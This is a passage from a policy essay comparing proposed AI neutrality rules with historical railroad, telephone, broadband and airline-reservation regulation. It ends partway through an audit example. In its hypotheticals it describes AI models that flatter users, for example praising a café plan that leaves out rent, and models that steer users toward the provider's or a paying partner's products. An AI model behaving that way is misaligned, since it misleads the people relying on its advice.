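The Hepburn Act's commodity clause barred railroads from carrying across state lines any goods they had mined or made themselves, except timber. It was aimed at railroads that were also in other businesses, such as coal mining. A published rate does little to protect an independent mine against a railroad that owns a mine, because the railroad pays the freight charge to itself. If the railroad raises the rate by 50 cents a ton for everyone, the independent mine loses 50 cents a ton, while the railroad collects the 50 cents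 its own mine pays. The Supreme Court soon narrowed the clause, deciding in 1909 that a railroad could carry coal from a company in which it merely held stock.

### The draft neutrality law for AI models

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, made an early case for applying such rules to AI. They worried that companies with the best models could extend their market power into the products that other firms build on those models, and they suggested utility-style regulation with equal access rights. Ramzanali and Rajan turned the idea into a draft statute in January 2026.

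The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* proposes a general rule that borrows its language from telephone law. A model provider could not unjustly or unreasonably discriminate among "similarly situated customers" in what it charges or how it serves them. The rule would cover fees, discounts and free trials, as well as access, speed, reliability, request limits and which model versions a customer can use. Providers could still charge more for faster service, but they would have to treat customers equally within each tier.

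The rule also covers customers that the provider owns, has invested in, or partners with, and customers that have invested in the provider. Ramzanali and Rajan mention Harvey, a legal software startup that builds on OpenAI's models and has received investment from OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI has a reason to serve Harvey better than other legal startups, and no law currently prevents that. It is less clear whether the rule covers a provider's own products. ChatGPT is not a customer of OpenAI in the ordinary sense, but Ramzanali and Rajan say they want the rule to cover a provider's own uses of its model.

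The draft then prohibits several specific practices. A provider could not:

- bundle a model with a product that the customer doesn't need in order to use it;
- favor its affiliates when computing power runs short;
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- use confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app.

It would also have to post its prices, its reasons for denying service and its policies on service quality.

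The exceptions are fairly narrow. A provider could refuse to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that are on federal sanctions, export-control or security lists, and it could comply with other laws and court orders. The last exception, for fraud, security incidents and illegal activity, is loosely worded. Read literally, it means that the law does not require a provider to protect against fraud, but its purpose must be to let a provider refuse service to prevent fraud.

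| Railroad rule | Counterpart in the AI draft |
|---|---|
| Publish rates (1887) | Post prices and policies on denial and service quality |
| No rebates in similar circumstances (1887) | No unjust discrimination among similarly situated customers |
| No undue preference (1887) | Nearly the same words |
| Any departure from the published rate is an offense (1903) | None, though an unposted discount would break the posting rule |
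| Accepting a rebate is an offense (1903) | None |
| Commission may cap rates (1906) | None |
| Railroads may not carry their own goods (1906) | None; a provider may build its own apps but not favor them |

The draft is closer to the law of 1887 than to the law of 1903. A startup that received slow service would have to prove that it was similarly situated to a customer that received fast service, and that the difference was unreasonable. Prosecutors in railroad cases almost always failed to prove that kind of claim. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the law, suggesting the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency, possibly alongside lawsuits by states and private parties. Their sample text sets no penalty, so nobody can yet compare the cost of a violation with the profit from one.

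Equal prices also do little to restrain a provider that runs its own apps, just as they did little to restrain a railroad that owned a coal mine. Anthropic could raise token prices equally for its own coding tool and an independent one, but only the independent one would be worse off, because Anthropic would be paying itself.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a coding tool. In April 2025 it had $100 million in annualized revenue, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. On May 5, reporters wrote that they had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would cut off the tool's direct access to several Claude models within five days. Windsurf used Claude by default, and some of its users left for competitors.

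Anthropic gave two explanations. A spokesperson said the company was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships" in allocating capacity. Two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan told a TechCrunch conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf later fell through. Google hired Windsurf's leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought the rest of the company.

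Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic had another possible motive, because it was starting to sell its own coding tool, Claude Code. They argue that their rule would have protected Windsurf. That seems right if Anthropic wanted to help Claude Code, but its stated reason is harder to dismiss. A company that is about to belong to your main competitor may not be similarly situated to your other customers. Railroad law allowed for something like this, since the 1887 Act did not require a railroad to let a competing railroad use its tracks or terminals. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's summary concedes that some people might see Anthropic's stated reason as normal and perhaps even healthy competition.

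A court would also have to decide Anthropic's real motive, which the public record doesn't establish. If computing power was scarce, Anthropic had to ration it, and a customer on its way to OpenAI was an obvious one to drop.

Disputes like this one may become more common. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked its competitor xAI from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool, so it was now refusing a customer of its customer. Ramzanali and Wheeler warned in May that if SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor, the tool and xAI's Grok models would have a reason to favor each other. SpaceX has since bought it and renamed it Grok Build, according to DevOps.com (December 2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...*

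### Raising a rival's costs without raising the price

A provider can hurt a competitor without cutting it off. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs, in which a firm makes its competitors' business more expensive or their product worse and profits when their customers switch to its own product. Crane thinks the Standard Oil drawbacks may have worked this way, as a hidden tax on rival refiners.

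Suppose a model provider makes $5 a month in token profit from each user of an independent coding tool and $15 from each user of its own tool. It starts answering the independent tool's requests more slowly, and 100 users give up on that tool. The provider loses $500 a month. If at least 34 of those users switch to its own tool, it gains at least $510, so the slowdown is profitable even though no price has changed. A penalty changes the result only if the independent tool can show that the slowdown happened.

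In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) expect harm to AI developers to come mainly from small, persistent differences in service rather than open refusals. A provider might run its own product's requests first or hold back new features from outside developers. It can explain almost any difference by pointing to capacity, safety or abuse prevention. It may also prefer to weaken competitors without driving them out of business, since it earns money from the tokens they use.

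They propose an audit to detect this. The auditor would compare how quickly a provider answers requests from its own products and from outside developers who pay for the same tier, in the same region and at similar levels of demand. The comparison would focus on the slowest responses, for example by measuring the time within which the provider answers 99% of requests. If that time is 8 seconds for the provider's own coding tool and 10 seconds for an independent one, the gap is 25%. A gap of more than 15% that persists over a seven-day window would count as a warning sign unless the provider had documented an objective reason. The same test would apply to the share of requests that the provider refuses.

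The audit would address the problem that made the 1887 Act ineffective, which was that comparing shippers was difficult. The Elkins Act replaced that comparison with a simple one between the filed rate and the bill. The audit would provide a similarly simple check on speed, for which there is no bill, without requiring private user data or the model's weights.

But the 15% threshold is only an example, and Besanson and Celani report no measurements to support it. A provider could hold a competitor at 14% indefinitely. Its own products may also be faster for legitimate reasons, such as running in the same data center as the model, and an auditor would have to separate that advantage from deliberate slowing. Developers can time their own requests but not the provider's internal ones, so the audit depends on disclosure by the company being audited. Even a provider that answered everyone equally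 fast could still give outside developers an older model.

Besanson and Celani would apply their rules only to gatekeepers, meaning providers that other products depend on, that are hard to switch away from, and that compete with their own customers. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft has no such condition, so a ten-person company selling access to a small model would have the same duties as OpenAI.

### Whether equal terms reach the user

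Most of the draft would not directly help the woman who asks an assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon, because it governs the terms on which customers get access to a model, not the model's answers.

Besides protecting similarly situated customers, the draft forbids undue preference for "any particular person or class of persons", which arguably includes a hotel that pays for recommendations. But a court would probably read the phrase as covering only customers, because the draft's next paragraph applies the ban to customers, and Ramzanali and Rajan describe their aim as neutrality among customers.

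Equal terms could help users indirectly, through competition. Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that users benefited when startups built coding tools that competed with the model providers' own. Railroad history gives this some support. If Granitz and Klein are right, Standard Oil could not keep charging monopoly prices when the railroads competed, so better terms for other refiners reached the people who bought the oil. But those buyers could see what they were paying, while the traveller cannot see that the answer left out a better hotel.

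Competition could still make manipulation riskier for a provider. In the earlier example, the provider lost money by steering purchases if this drove away more than one subscriber in 165. If subscribers noticed open persuasion as often as people did in the e-book experiment, the provider would lose money if more than about one in 37 of those who noticed left. People are more likely to leave if a good independent travel assistant exists, and a startup is more likely to build one if it does not expect the provider to slow it down or cut it off.

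An independent developer can also check a model in ways that a traveller can't. A startup that sells honest travel advice by subscription could ask several models the same thousand questions and buy access to the one that steers travellers least. The draft would help by banning charges for switching models or using several at once, and by barring providers from punishing customers that shop around.

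This depends on the startup wanting to give honest advice. The travel site in Wu and colleagues' experiment was the kind of business that equal terms would protect, and it instructed the model to favor airlines that paid a commission. Cheap and reliable access would help such sites as much as honest ones. More competition among assistants could also lead them to flatter users more.

If a provider has trained its model to prefer the provider's own products, or has never removed such a preference, every assistant built on that model may inherit it, including independent ones. Wu and colleagues found that instructions from the developer don't reliably fix this.

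Equal terms might even push providers toward steering users. After the Elkins Act made rebates risky, some railroads gave favors through damage claims, credit and theatrical advertising instead. Similarly, a provider that can no longer slow down a competing calendar app could have its assistant recommend the provider's own calendar. That would win over many of the same users, and the draft would probably not forbid it.

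## Keeping the carrier out of the services it carries: telephony and broadband

American regulators faced the same problem in the telephone industry as they had with railroads that owned coal mines, because one company ran the network and also made the telephones. They first gave customers the right to attach other firms' equipment, then required separate subsidiaries, and finally broke up the company. For broadband, they relied instead on a nondiscrimination rule, which they repeatedly adopted and then lost.

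### Why Bell shut out other firms' telephones

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network until the 1980s. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Bell's local companies provided more than 85% of local service in the 1970s. Another subsidiary had over 85% of the long-distance market, and Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm, had 82% of the market for telephone equipment. Bell's rules barred customers from attaching anything to their lines that Bell had not supplied.

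It isn't obvious why a monopolist would want such a rule, because better telephones make a telephone line worth more. Suppose Bell spends $8 a month to provide a line and $1 to provide a telephone (these figures are invented). A household would pay up to $15 a month for a line with a Bell telephone, or up to $17 for a line with a better telephone that an outside firm rents out for $2. Bell earns $6 if it supplies both the line and the telephone. If it allows the outside firm's telephone, it can charge $15 for the line alone and earn $7.

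Now suppose a state commission caps the price of the line at $9, but Bell can still charge $4 for the telephone. Bell earns $4 if it supplies both and only $1 if the household rents its telephone elsewhere. Because the cap stops Bell from charging more for the line, it earns more by shutting out the outside firm. William Baxter, who led the government's case against AT&T in the early 1980s, called this theory about regulated monopolies the "Bell Doctrine", according to Joskow and Noll.

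Regulators also had some control over equipment prices, so the real incentives were less clear than in the example. Watzinger and Schnitzer call it debatable whether Bell had a reason to exclude competitors, since the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was supposed to stop it. But the courts found that Bell had both the "ability" and the "incentive" to exclude them, as Rosenblum recounts in *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*. Bell could also profit by selling to itself, because regulators set local rates to cover the local companies' costs. If those companies overpaid Western Electric, subscribers might end up paying the difference.

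### The Carterfone decision

The Carterfone was a cradle that connected a telephone handset to a two-way radio, so a caller could talk to someone on a mobile radio. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. Telephone companies warned customers that using one would bring penalties under AT&T's tariff, the terms it had filed with the FCC.

AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the telephone system without absolute control over every part of it, and that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the commissioners found no adequate evidence for either claim and struck down AT&T's ban on outside devices. They held that the ban was unreasonable because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, and discriminatory because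 AT&T allowed its own connecting devices. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards and exclude equipment that caused actual harm.

AT&T used that permission to require, from January 1969, that customers connect their own equipment only through a protective device AT&T supplied, according to History of Computer Communications. The rule let dozens of startups begin selling modems, but *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969*, from the same source, describes years of effort before they could compete without obstruction. In 1975 the FCC adopted its own technical standards, which let any manufacturer register a product without asking a telephone company. A model provider could copy AT&T's tactic by requiring outside apps to send their requests through a safety filter that the provider runs and charges for.

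Lawrence reports in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that the number of firms in the telephone equipment industry nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. He also credits the 1968 decision with new products, including the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem. The count starts a year before the decision and has no comparison group, and the spread of computers would have created demand for modems anyway. But few firms would have made modems if customers had not been allowed to connect them to the telephone network.

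### Separate companies for computer services

In 1966 the FCC began the first of its three Computer Inquiries, proceedings on how to treat computers that people reached by telephone. Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, explains that the FCC decided in 1971 to leave computer services unregulated because that market was already competitive. It was more worried that telephone companies selling such services themselves could deny competitors fair access to lines or subsidize their own computer services with telephone revenue. The FCC therefore required them to sell computer services through a separate affiliate and to treat competitors the same as that affiliate.

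This required defining what the telephone company itself could sell. The second inquiry, which ended in 1980, settled on "basic" service, meaning transmission that leaves the customer's information unchanged, and classed everything else as "enhanced." Cannon's *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete* describes enhanced services as those in which a computer modifies the user's information or creates new information in response to a command. Voicemail and internet access both counted as enhanced.

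The subsidiary that sold enhanced services could not own lines. It had to buy access to them at the published price and put its dealings with the parent company in writing. The parent could not promote the subsidiary's services, so a telephone company could not use its contact with customers to recommend its own internet provider. The FCC also limited how carriers could use customers' records to sell them other things.

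The third inquiry, in 1986, let telephone companies offer enhanced services without a separate subsidiary if they gave competitors the same interfaces and charged their own services the published rates. In 1994 a federal appeals court found that the FCC had not adequately explained this retreat, and the rules were still unsettled years later. By 2001, though, North America had about 7,100 internet service providers, and most Americans could choose among seven or more. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) concludes that the FCC's actions contributed to the internet's success. They were probably not the only cause, as Oxman also credits an exemption that spared internet providers the access charges that long-distance companies paid to local telephone companies.

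### The breakup of the Bell System

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T, alleging that Bell had refused to connect competing long-distance companies and other firms' equipment, and had steered its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. AT&T settled in January 1982. The US District Court for the District of Columbia issued the *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) in August, and the breakup took effect on January 1, 1984. Seven new regional companies took over the local networks. They had to give every long-distance company equal access, and they could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business and Western Electric.

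The local telephone companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. That drop is the closest thing to a measurement of Bell's self-preferencing. The companies still needed switches and cables, but their owner no longer made them, and about a third of their purchases moved to other suppliers. Some of those purchases would have moved anyway as competitors brought out new products. The Carterfone decision had hardly affected these purchases in fourteen years, because it let customers choose their own equipment but didn't restrict what Bell bought for itself.

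More manufacturers also entered the market. Watzinger and Schnitzer count 259 active makers of telephone equipment in 1982 and 403 in 1987. To measure innovation, they compared patents in the technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19% more patents in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison (margin of error 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, or 107 patents a year, but it produced as many important patents as before.

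Patents are a rough measure of innovation, and the spread of computer networks in the 1980s may have increased patenting in telecommunications more than in other fields. The case that the breakup was a cause is stronger because research spending in the industry also jumped afterward, and because a similar analysis of the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil found 14.9% more patents in oil technologies.

Productivity growth in the equipment industry also rose after deregulation. Olley and Pakes (1992), in *The Dynamics Of Productivity In The Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, found that the gain came from productive plants expanding while unproductive ones shrank or closed, rather than from faster improvement at the average plant.

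An earlier settlement had less effect within the industry. In 1956 AT&T agreed to license all its existing patents for free, but it kept both the network and Western Electric. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that inventions building on those patents increased, but only outside telecommunications. The patents were probably of little use to a rival telephone maker because customers could not attach its telephones to AT&T's network.

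Mergers have since undone the breakup of AT&T in key respects, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026).

### Two decades of net neutrality

Congress and the FCC never separated broadband carriers from the services that ran over their lines. Comcast sold both internet access and cable television, and AT&T owned a film studio for several years. Net neutrality rules were supposed to stop such companies from favoring their own services, but the rules were repeatedly adopted and removed after court rulings and elections.

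| Federal rule | How it ended |
|---|---|
| Telephone companies' broadband counted as common carriage (until 2005) | The FCC reclassified it |
| Four principles without binding force (2005) | In 2010 a court ruled that the FCC could not enforce them against Comcast |
| 2010 order: no blocking, and no unreasonable discrimination on home connections | In January 2014 a court ruled that this imposed common carriage on companies the FCC had not classified as carriers |
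| 2015 order: broadband is common carriage; no blocking, slowing or paid priority | The FCC repealed it in a 2017 order that took effect in June 2018 |
| 2024 order: much the same as 2015 | The Sixth Circuit appeals court suspended it before it took effect and struck it down in January 2025 |

These changes form a rough natural experiment. In 2005 Madison River, a small telephone company in North Carolina, blocked Vonage, whose cheap internet calls competed with its telephone service. The FCC still had common carrier powers over telephone companies' broadband, and within weeks Madison River agreed to stop and paid $15,000.

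Two years later, when only the nonbinding principles applied, users of the file-sharing program BitTorrent noticed that uploads over Comcast kept failing. The Associated Press tried to share a copy of the Bible and found that Comcast was sending each computer forged messages that the other had ended the connection. Comcast said it was managing congestion, but it also sold cable television, and people were using BitTorrent to get video. The FCC ordered Comcast to stop in 2008, in the order that the court threw out in 2010.

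AT&T's treatment of its own video service is the clearest case of self-preferencing. When AT&T launched HBO Max in 2020, after the repeal, watching it did not count against AT&T customers' mobile data limits, but watching Netflix did. AT&T said that any video company could buy the same exemption and that HBO Max was paying for it. But AT&T owned HBO Max, so it was paying itself, like the railroad that owned a coal mine. AT&T ended the exemption in March 2021, when California began to enforce its own net neutrality law. It ended it in other states too, saying that the internet does not recognize state borders.

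In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (2019), Fangfan Li and colleagues also measured how carriers treat video, using a phone app called Wehe. The app plays back a recording of, say, Netflix traffic over the user's connection, then plays it again with every bit flipped. The two versions have the same size and timing, but the carrier can recognize only the first as Netflix. If the first is consistently slower, the carrier is slowing Netflix.

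In more than a million tests that about 126,000 users ran from January 2018 to January 2019, the large American mobile carriers all slowed some video, often to about 1.5 megabits per second, too slow for high definition. They slowed it at all hours, so congestion was not the reason. Bloomberg reported from the same project that AT&T slowed Netflix in 70% of tests and YouTube in 74%, but did not slow Amazon's Prime Video. That looks like favoritism, but the carriers' software may have recognized some services better than others.

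This practice began before the repeal. T-Mobile started slowing video by default in November 2015, five months after the strict rules took effect, and let customers switch the limit off. The FCC looked into related practices but dropped its inquiries in early 2017 under a new chairman. Paid fast lanes for websites, which supporters of the rules had predicted, did not become common after 2018, perhaps because carriers expected the rules to return or because states had passed their own.

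The evidence that the rules changed carriers' behavior is modest. Madison River and AT&T ended the disputed practices when an enforceable rule applied to them, but mobile carriers slowed video whether or not one applied. Nearly all the disputes became public because an outsider could show what the carrier was doing.

### Whether the rules reduced investment

Carriers argued that they would build less if they could not decide how to earn money from their networks. The American studies conflict even on whether such limits reduce or increase building.

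Free Press, an advocacy group that supports net neutrality, found in *It's Working* (2017) that capital spending by publicly traded internet providers was about 5% higher in the two years after the 2015 vote than in the two years before. The economist Hal Singer calculated that spending by the twelve largest providers fell 5.6% between 2014 and 2016, once he excluded spending unrelated to American broadband, such as AT&T's Mexican network and the phones Sprint leased to its customers. A before-and-after comparison can't show what carriers would have spent without the rules, and here even whether spending rose or fell depends on what counts as broadband spending.

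In *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment* (2017), George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the FCC's broadband rules, tried to estimate their effect on investment. He compared telecommunications investment with investment in other industries that had followed a similar trend. From 2011 to 2015 it was 20% to 30% lower than the comparison predicted, or $30 billion to $40 billion a year. But he dated the effect from 2010, when the FCC first proposed treating broadband as common carriage, five years before it did so. His estimate would also include the effect of anything else that held back telecommunications investment after the financial crisis.

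The strongest evidence that net neutrality rules reduce investment comes from abroad. Briglauer and colleagues (2022), in *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks*, studied 32 mostly rich countries from 2003 to 2019 and estimated that the rules cut investment in fiber by 22% to 25%. Many of those countries are in the European Union and adopted the same rules at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of other changes in Europe then. Some loss of investment seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

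### Why a model is not a passive wire

Neutrality rules were practical for telephone and broadband companies because these companies carried other people's messages. American law defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". A sender can detect a late letter or an altered email by comparing what arrived, and when, with what they sent. The Wehe app also worked because its researchers knew exactly what they had sent and how fast it should have arrived.

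Lawrence contrasts telephone networks, which he calls "passive pipes", with AI models, which produce content themselves. To explain internet access, Oxman compared an oil pipeline, which delivers the oil that went into it, with a refinery, which takes in oil and sends out gasoline. A model is much more like the refinery. The traveller who asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon sends a dozen words and gets back three new paragraphs, with no original to compare them to.

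US law also distinguishes carrying information from generating it. The 1996 Telecommunications Act defines an "information service" as, among other things, a capability for "generating" information, and information services are exempt from common carrier duties. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit put even internet access in this category. A court would be very unlikely to classify an AI model differently, so Congress or a state would have to pass a new law to impose carrier duties on model providers. Rules about the content of a model's answers would also face free-speech objections that rules about transmission mostly avoid.

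Part of a provider's service resembles a wire. The audit that Besanson and Celani propose could check that part, but it would not show whether the answers favor anyone.

The difference also affects what separation can achieve. Bell controlled which equipment and companies could connect to its network, but it did not write what a swindler said to a pensioner over the telephone. Once the local companies had no stake in equipment or long distance, they had little reason left to be unfair about connections. A model company with no stake in any assistant would still write the answers of every assistant that used its model.

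### How strong the reason to favor an assistant is

Nobody caps API prices, so model providers do not have the motive the Bell Doctrine describes. A provider whose model is popular with developers can charge them more. The Brookings article argues, however, that competition and open models are reducing profits on models, and that providers are moving into applications to earn more. Competition could then hold down the price of a model much as a commission held down the price of a telephone line. But a badly treated developer can switch providers, which a Bell customer could not do, so a provider risks more than Bell did by shutting others out.

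Lawrence expects the pressure to come through app stores and restrictive licenses rather than outright bans. He thinks rules requiring standard interfaces might help, as they did for telephones. The Brookings article proposes starting with nondiscrimination and adding further oversight later. Separation would go further than either proposal.

### An independent assistant on a separated model

Suppose a new law splits an AI company in two. One, Modelco, trains the model and sells access to it through an API. The other, Chatco, takes over the chatbot and the calendar app. Harbor, an independent startup, also runs an assistant on Modelco's model and charges its subscribers $15 a month.

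Before the split, the company had a reason to slow Harbor down because, like the provider in the earlier coding tools example, it earned more from users of its own product. After the split, Modelco makes $5 a month in token profit from each person, whether they use Harbor or Chatco. If it slows Harbor down and 100 people leave, it loses $500 a month and can at best earn that back if all of them switch to Chatco. Modelco therefore has no reason to slow Harbor down or withhold its newest model from it, and Harbor no longer needs an auditor to prove a slowdown.

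Suppose that before the split, the company's training led the model to recommend the company's own calendar in 400 of 1,000 conversations where users asked which calendar app to use. The day after the split, the model is unchanged, so it still recommends that calendar to Harbor subscribers at the same rate, though Modelco no longer earns anything from it. Modelco has no reason to preserve this bias, but it has little reason to spend money removing it unless Harbor tests for it and complains. The next version could even have the same bias if Modelco trains it partly on text the old model generated.

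The subscriber then asks for help with a small website that answers her customers' questions automatically. The model writes code that sends those questions to Modelco's API, though a competing model might cost her half as much. Modelco still profits from this recommendation, because separating models from assistants does not stop a model from recommending itself.

Next she pastes in a plan to open a café with her savings. The plan leaves out rent, but the model tells her it is exciting and well thought out, because people who rated answers during its training preferred praise. Modelco has as much reason as before not to correct this if assistants that make users feel encouraged keep more subscribers and the companies running them buy more tokens.

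Harbor could try to correct this with its own instructions to the model, though such instructions sometimes backfired in Wu and colleagues' experiments. It could pay for retraining, if Modelco allows it, or switch to another provider. It could also take commissions from hotels and tell the model to favor them, and the law that split the company would not prohibit this.

Separation could even open a new route for paid favoritism. A hotel chain might offer Modelco money to train its model to favor the chain, which would affect Harbor, Chatco and every other assistant built on the model. Telephone companies had nothing like this to sell. Modelco might refuse for fear of losing developers who test the model's answers, but a law that only bans owning assistants would allow the deal. A separation rule for AI would need to cover payments as well as ownership, as the railroad laws eventually did.

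Lawmakers would also have to decide where the model ends and the assistant begins. Telephone regulators could draw the line at transmitting information without changing it. AI has no such natural boundary, because much of what people think of as an assistant's character, including its warmth and its readiness to agree, comes from the later stages of training the model. If Modelco does that training, Chatco and Harbor add little more than an interface and a set of instructions. If the law instead lets Modelco sell only a raw model that predicts text, each assistant company has to finish the training itself. Harbor might not be able to afford that, but Chatco could. Chatco, which collects the subscriptions and sells the ads, would then decide how much the assistant flatters and what it recommends.

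Splitting the company would have drawbacks too. Modelco and Chatco would each want a profit margin, which could raise the price to users. Modelco would also no longer directly see the conversations that show where its model fails. Bell's experience is mildly reassuring, since its most important inventions did not decline after the breakup. Modelco would also lose users' ratings of its answers, which help it correct mistakes but can also teach a model to flatter.

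## Neutrality rules for an AI model's own answers

Lawmakers who wanted to stop an AI model from favoring its company's products would have to regulate the recommendations themselves, because splitting up the company would not stop them. A nondiscrimination duty could protect both the businesses that the assistant would otherwise leave out, such as a calendar app or a hotel, and the users who would not hear about them. American regulators tried something similar with airline tickets for twenty years.

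### How airlines listed their own flights first

Before the internet, most travelers bought airline tickets from travel agents, who looked up flights on a computer reservation system. The Department of Justice said in 2003 that airlines had owned five of the six systems in 1984. American owned Sabre, for example, and United owned Apollo. Agents brought in 60% of airline revenue at the time and made 90% of those sales through these systems. Most agencies used only one system, so an airline that wanted their customers often had to appear in a competitor's.

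A reservation system's screen showed only a few flights at a time, and busy travel agents tended to book one of the first they saw. According to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), the airlines that owned the systems often listed their own flights above competitors' flights that suited the customer better, and left out some attractive flights and fares. Travelers never saw the screen, so if they later heard about a better flight, they might well assume it had sold out.

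Airlines that owned computerized reservation systems estimated that ownership raised their ticket revenue by 9% to 24%. These figures come from *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (Rezendes, 1988), testimony by an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

In November 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned biased displays in reservation systems. Operators could no longer use an airline's identity to decide which flights to show or in what order. They could choose other criteria, such as departure time or length of journey, but had to apply them consistently and disclose them to the airlines. They could also still sell advertising on the screen. Nobody had to decide which flight was best, because the ban only excluded one factor from the ranking. The Justice Department concluded that the ban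 had ended the earlier abuses without significant enforcement problems.

### What the ban missed

After the ban, the owners kept much of their advantage. Their own estimates of the extra ticket revenue fell only to 9% to 15%, and the Department of Transportation separately estimated it at 12% to 40%. So the ban probably reduced the gain from owning a system, but by less than one might expect if most of the gain had come from the order of flights on the screen.

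The department attributed the rest to a "halo effect", meaning that agents favored the airline whose system they used and whose staff they dealt with. That airline also usually ran its internal reservation database on the same computers as the system, which several competitors told the GAO made its flights easier and more reliable to book. A calendar app made by the assistant's own provider could have both advantages, because users already trust the company and the app may connect to the assistant better than any other.

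Apollo's owners also found a way to favor their own flights without using an airline's name. In the 1990s its ranking favored connecting flights, which large airlines ran through their hubs, over one-stop flights, which smaller airlines flew from city to city. In a search for flights from Seattle to Burbank, Alaska Airlines' one-stop flight could appear well below connections that left up to an hour earlier and arrived later. Alaska estimated that this would cost it $15 million a year. In response, the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) added two more rules, one of which required every system to offer a display that did not automatically rank connections on a single airline ahead of connections between airlines.

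The 1984 rules also required each system to charge every airline the same booking fee. United and American complied by setting uniform fees that were higher overall, according to the GAO.

### Why the rules ended

By 2003 the American airlines had sold their systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. The Department of Transportation let most of the rules expire in January 2004 and the ban on biased displays in July.

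The department did not expect the bias to disappear. A system with no airline owner can still sell a better position to any airline that will pay, even though it has no flights of its own to favor. Sabre and another system, Amadeus, told the department that they should be free to do this. The previous section's imaginary Modelco faced the same temptation when a hotel chain offered to pay for favorable training. The department kept the ban for six more months, solely to give the industry time to prepare, and predicted that agents and travelers would increasingly check other sources.

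The current rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), relies mainly on disclosure. A flight search tool may favor an airline if a notice at the top of every set of results states that the order is not neutral. Flights that best match the user's search must still appear at least as prominently as the others. The rule might already cover an assistant that sells plane tickets, but it would not help the woman looking for a hotel in Lisbon, because the department's authority covers only air travel.

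The old ban did not apply to travel agencies either. American Airlines had given some of them software that could produce a screen showing only American's flights. The department considered prohibiting airlines from distributing such software, but decided that competition among agencies made a prohibition unnecessary. A neutrality rule for AI would have to specify whether it binds only the model provider or also a travel site that tells the model which airlines to favor.

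### Three kinds of neutrality

People who call for neutral AI can mean at least three different things, and an inspector would need different evidence for each.

**No payment may influence an answer.** This duty would cover the hotel commission. An inspector could start with contracts and bank records, then compare the assistant's answers with and without an advertiser's campaign. The Justice Department once favored an even simpler rule for airline reservation systems, a booking fee of zero, which would have kept airlines from paying a system to hurt a competitor.

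Payment does not have to be in cash. The Justice Department warned that a system might improve an airline's position in return for help with marketing in cities where the airline was strong. A hotel chain could likewise promise to buy many AI subscriptions for its staff.

A rule against favoring the provider's own products would apply, for example, when an assistant recommends its provider's calendar app over a competitor's. There may be no contract to inspect, because a company doesn't need to pay itself for a recommendation. An inspector would therefore have to rely on the assistant's answers and on records of how it chose among services.

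**No preference among viewpoints.** An inspector could ask an assistant for the best cases for and against raising the minimum wage, then compare their length, the number of caveats and how often it refused. That works for the minimum wage because most people accept that there are two respectable sides, but an assistant that argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead people. Someone has to decide which questions deserve balance, and people who disagree about politics will disagree about that too. Providers also have a weaker commercial motive to slant answers here, since they rarely earn more when users favor one side on the minimum wage.

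### Routing records

Assistants increasingly act for users as well as advise them. When a user says "book me a dentist for Tuesday", the assistant has to choose a booking service, which engineers call routing. Besides their checks on speed, Besanson and Celani propose that providers keep an auditable record of such choices. The record would list the eligible services, the one the model selected and its rank, if there was a ranking. It would also state whether any commercial relationship had limited the list or affected the ranking, but would not include the model's reasoning.

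Suppose the record for the dentist request lists three eligible booking services, one of them the provider's own, and shows that the provider excluded a fourth for not signing a partnership agreement. That record would be useful evidence, because without it the fourth company could see only that it was getting no bookings from the assistant.

But the record would not reveal a preference that comes from the model's training. If training has led the model to favor its provider's booking service, the record could accurately list three eligible services, show that the model selected the provider's own, and report no commercial influence. Besanson and Celani therefore pair the records with a test of whether the model selects the provider's services more often than objective benchmarks of quality, coverage and relevance would justify.

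### What an audit could show

Suppose a fair benchmark puts the provider's calendar first in 20% of cases. An auditor asks the assistant 1,000 different questions about calendars, and it puts the provider's calendar first in 260 answers, or 26%.

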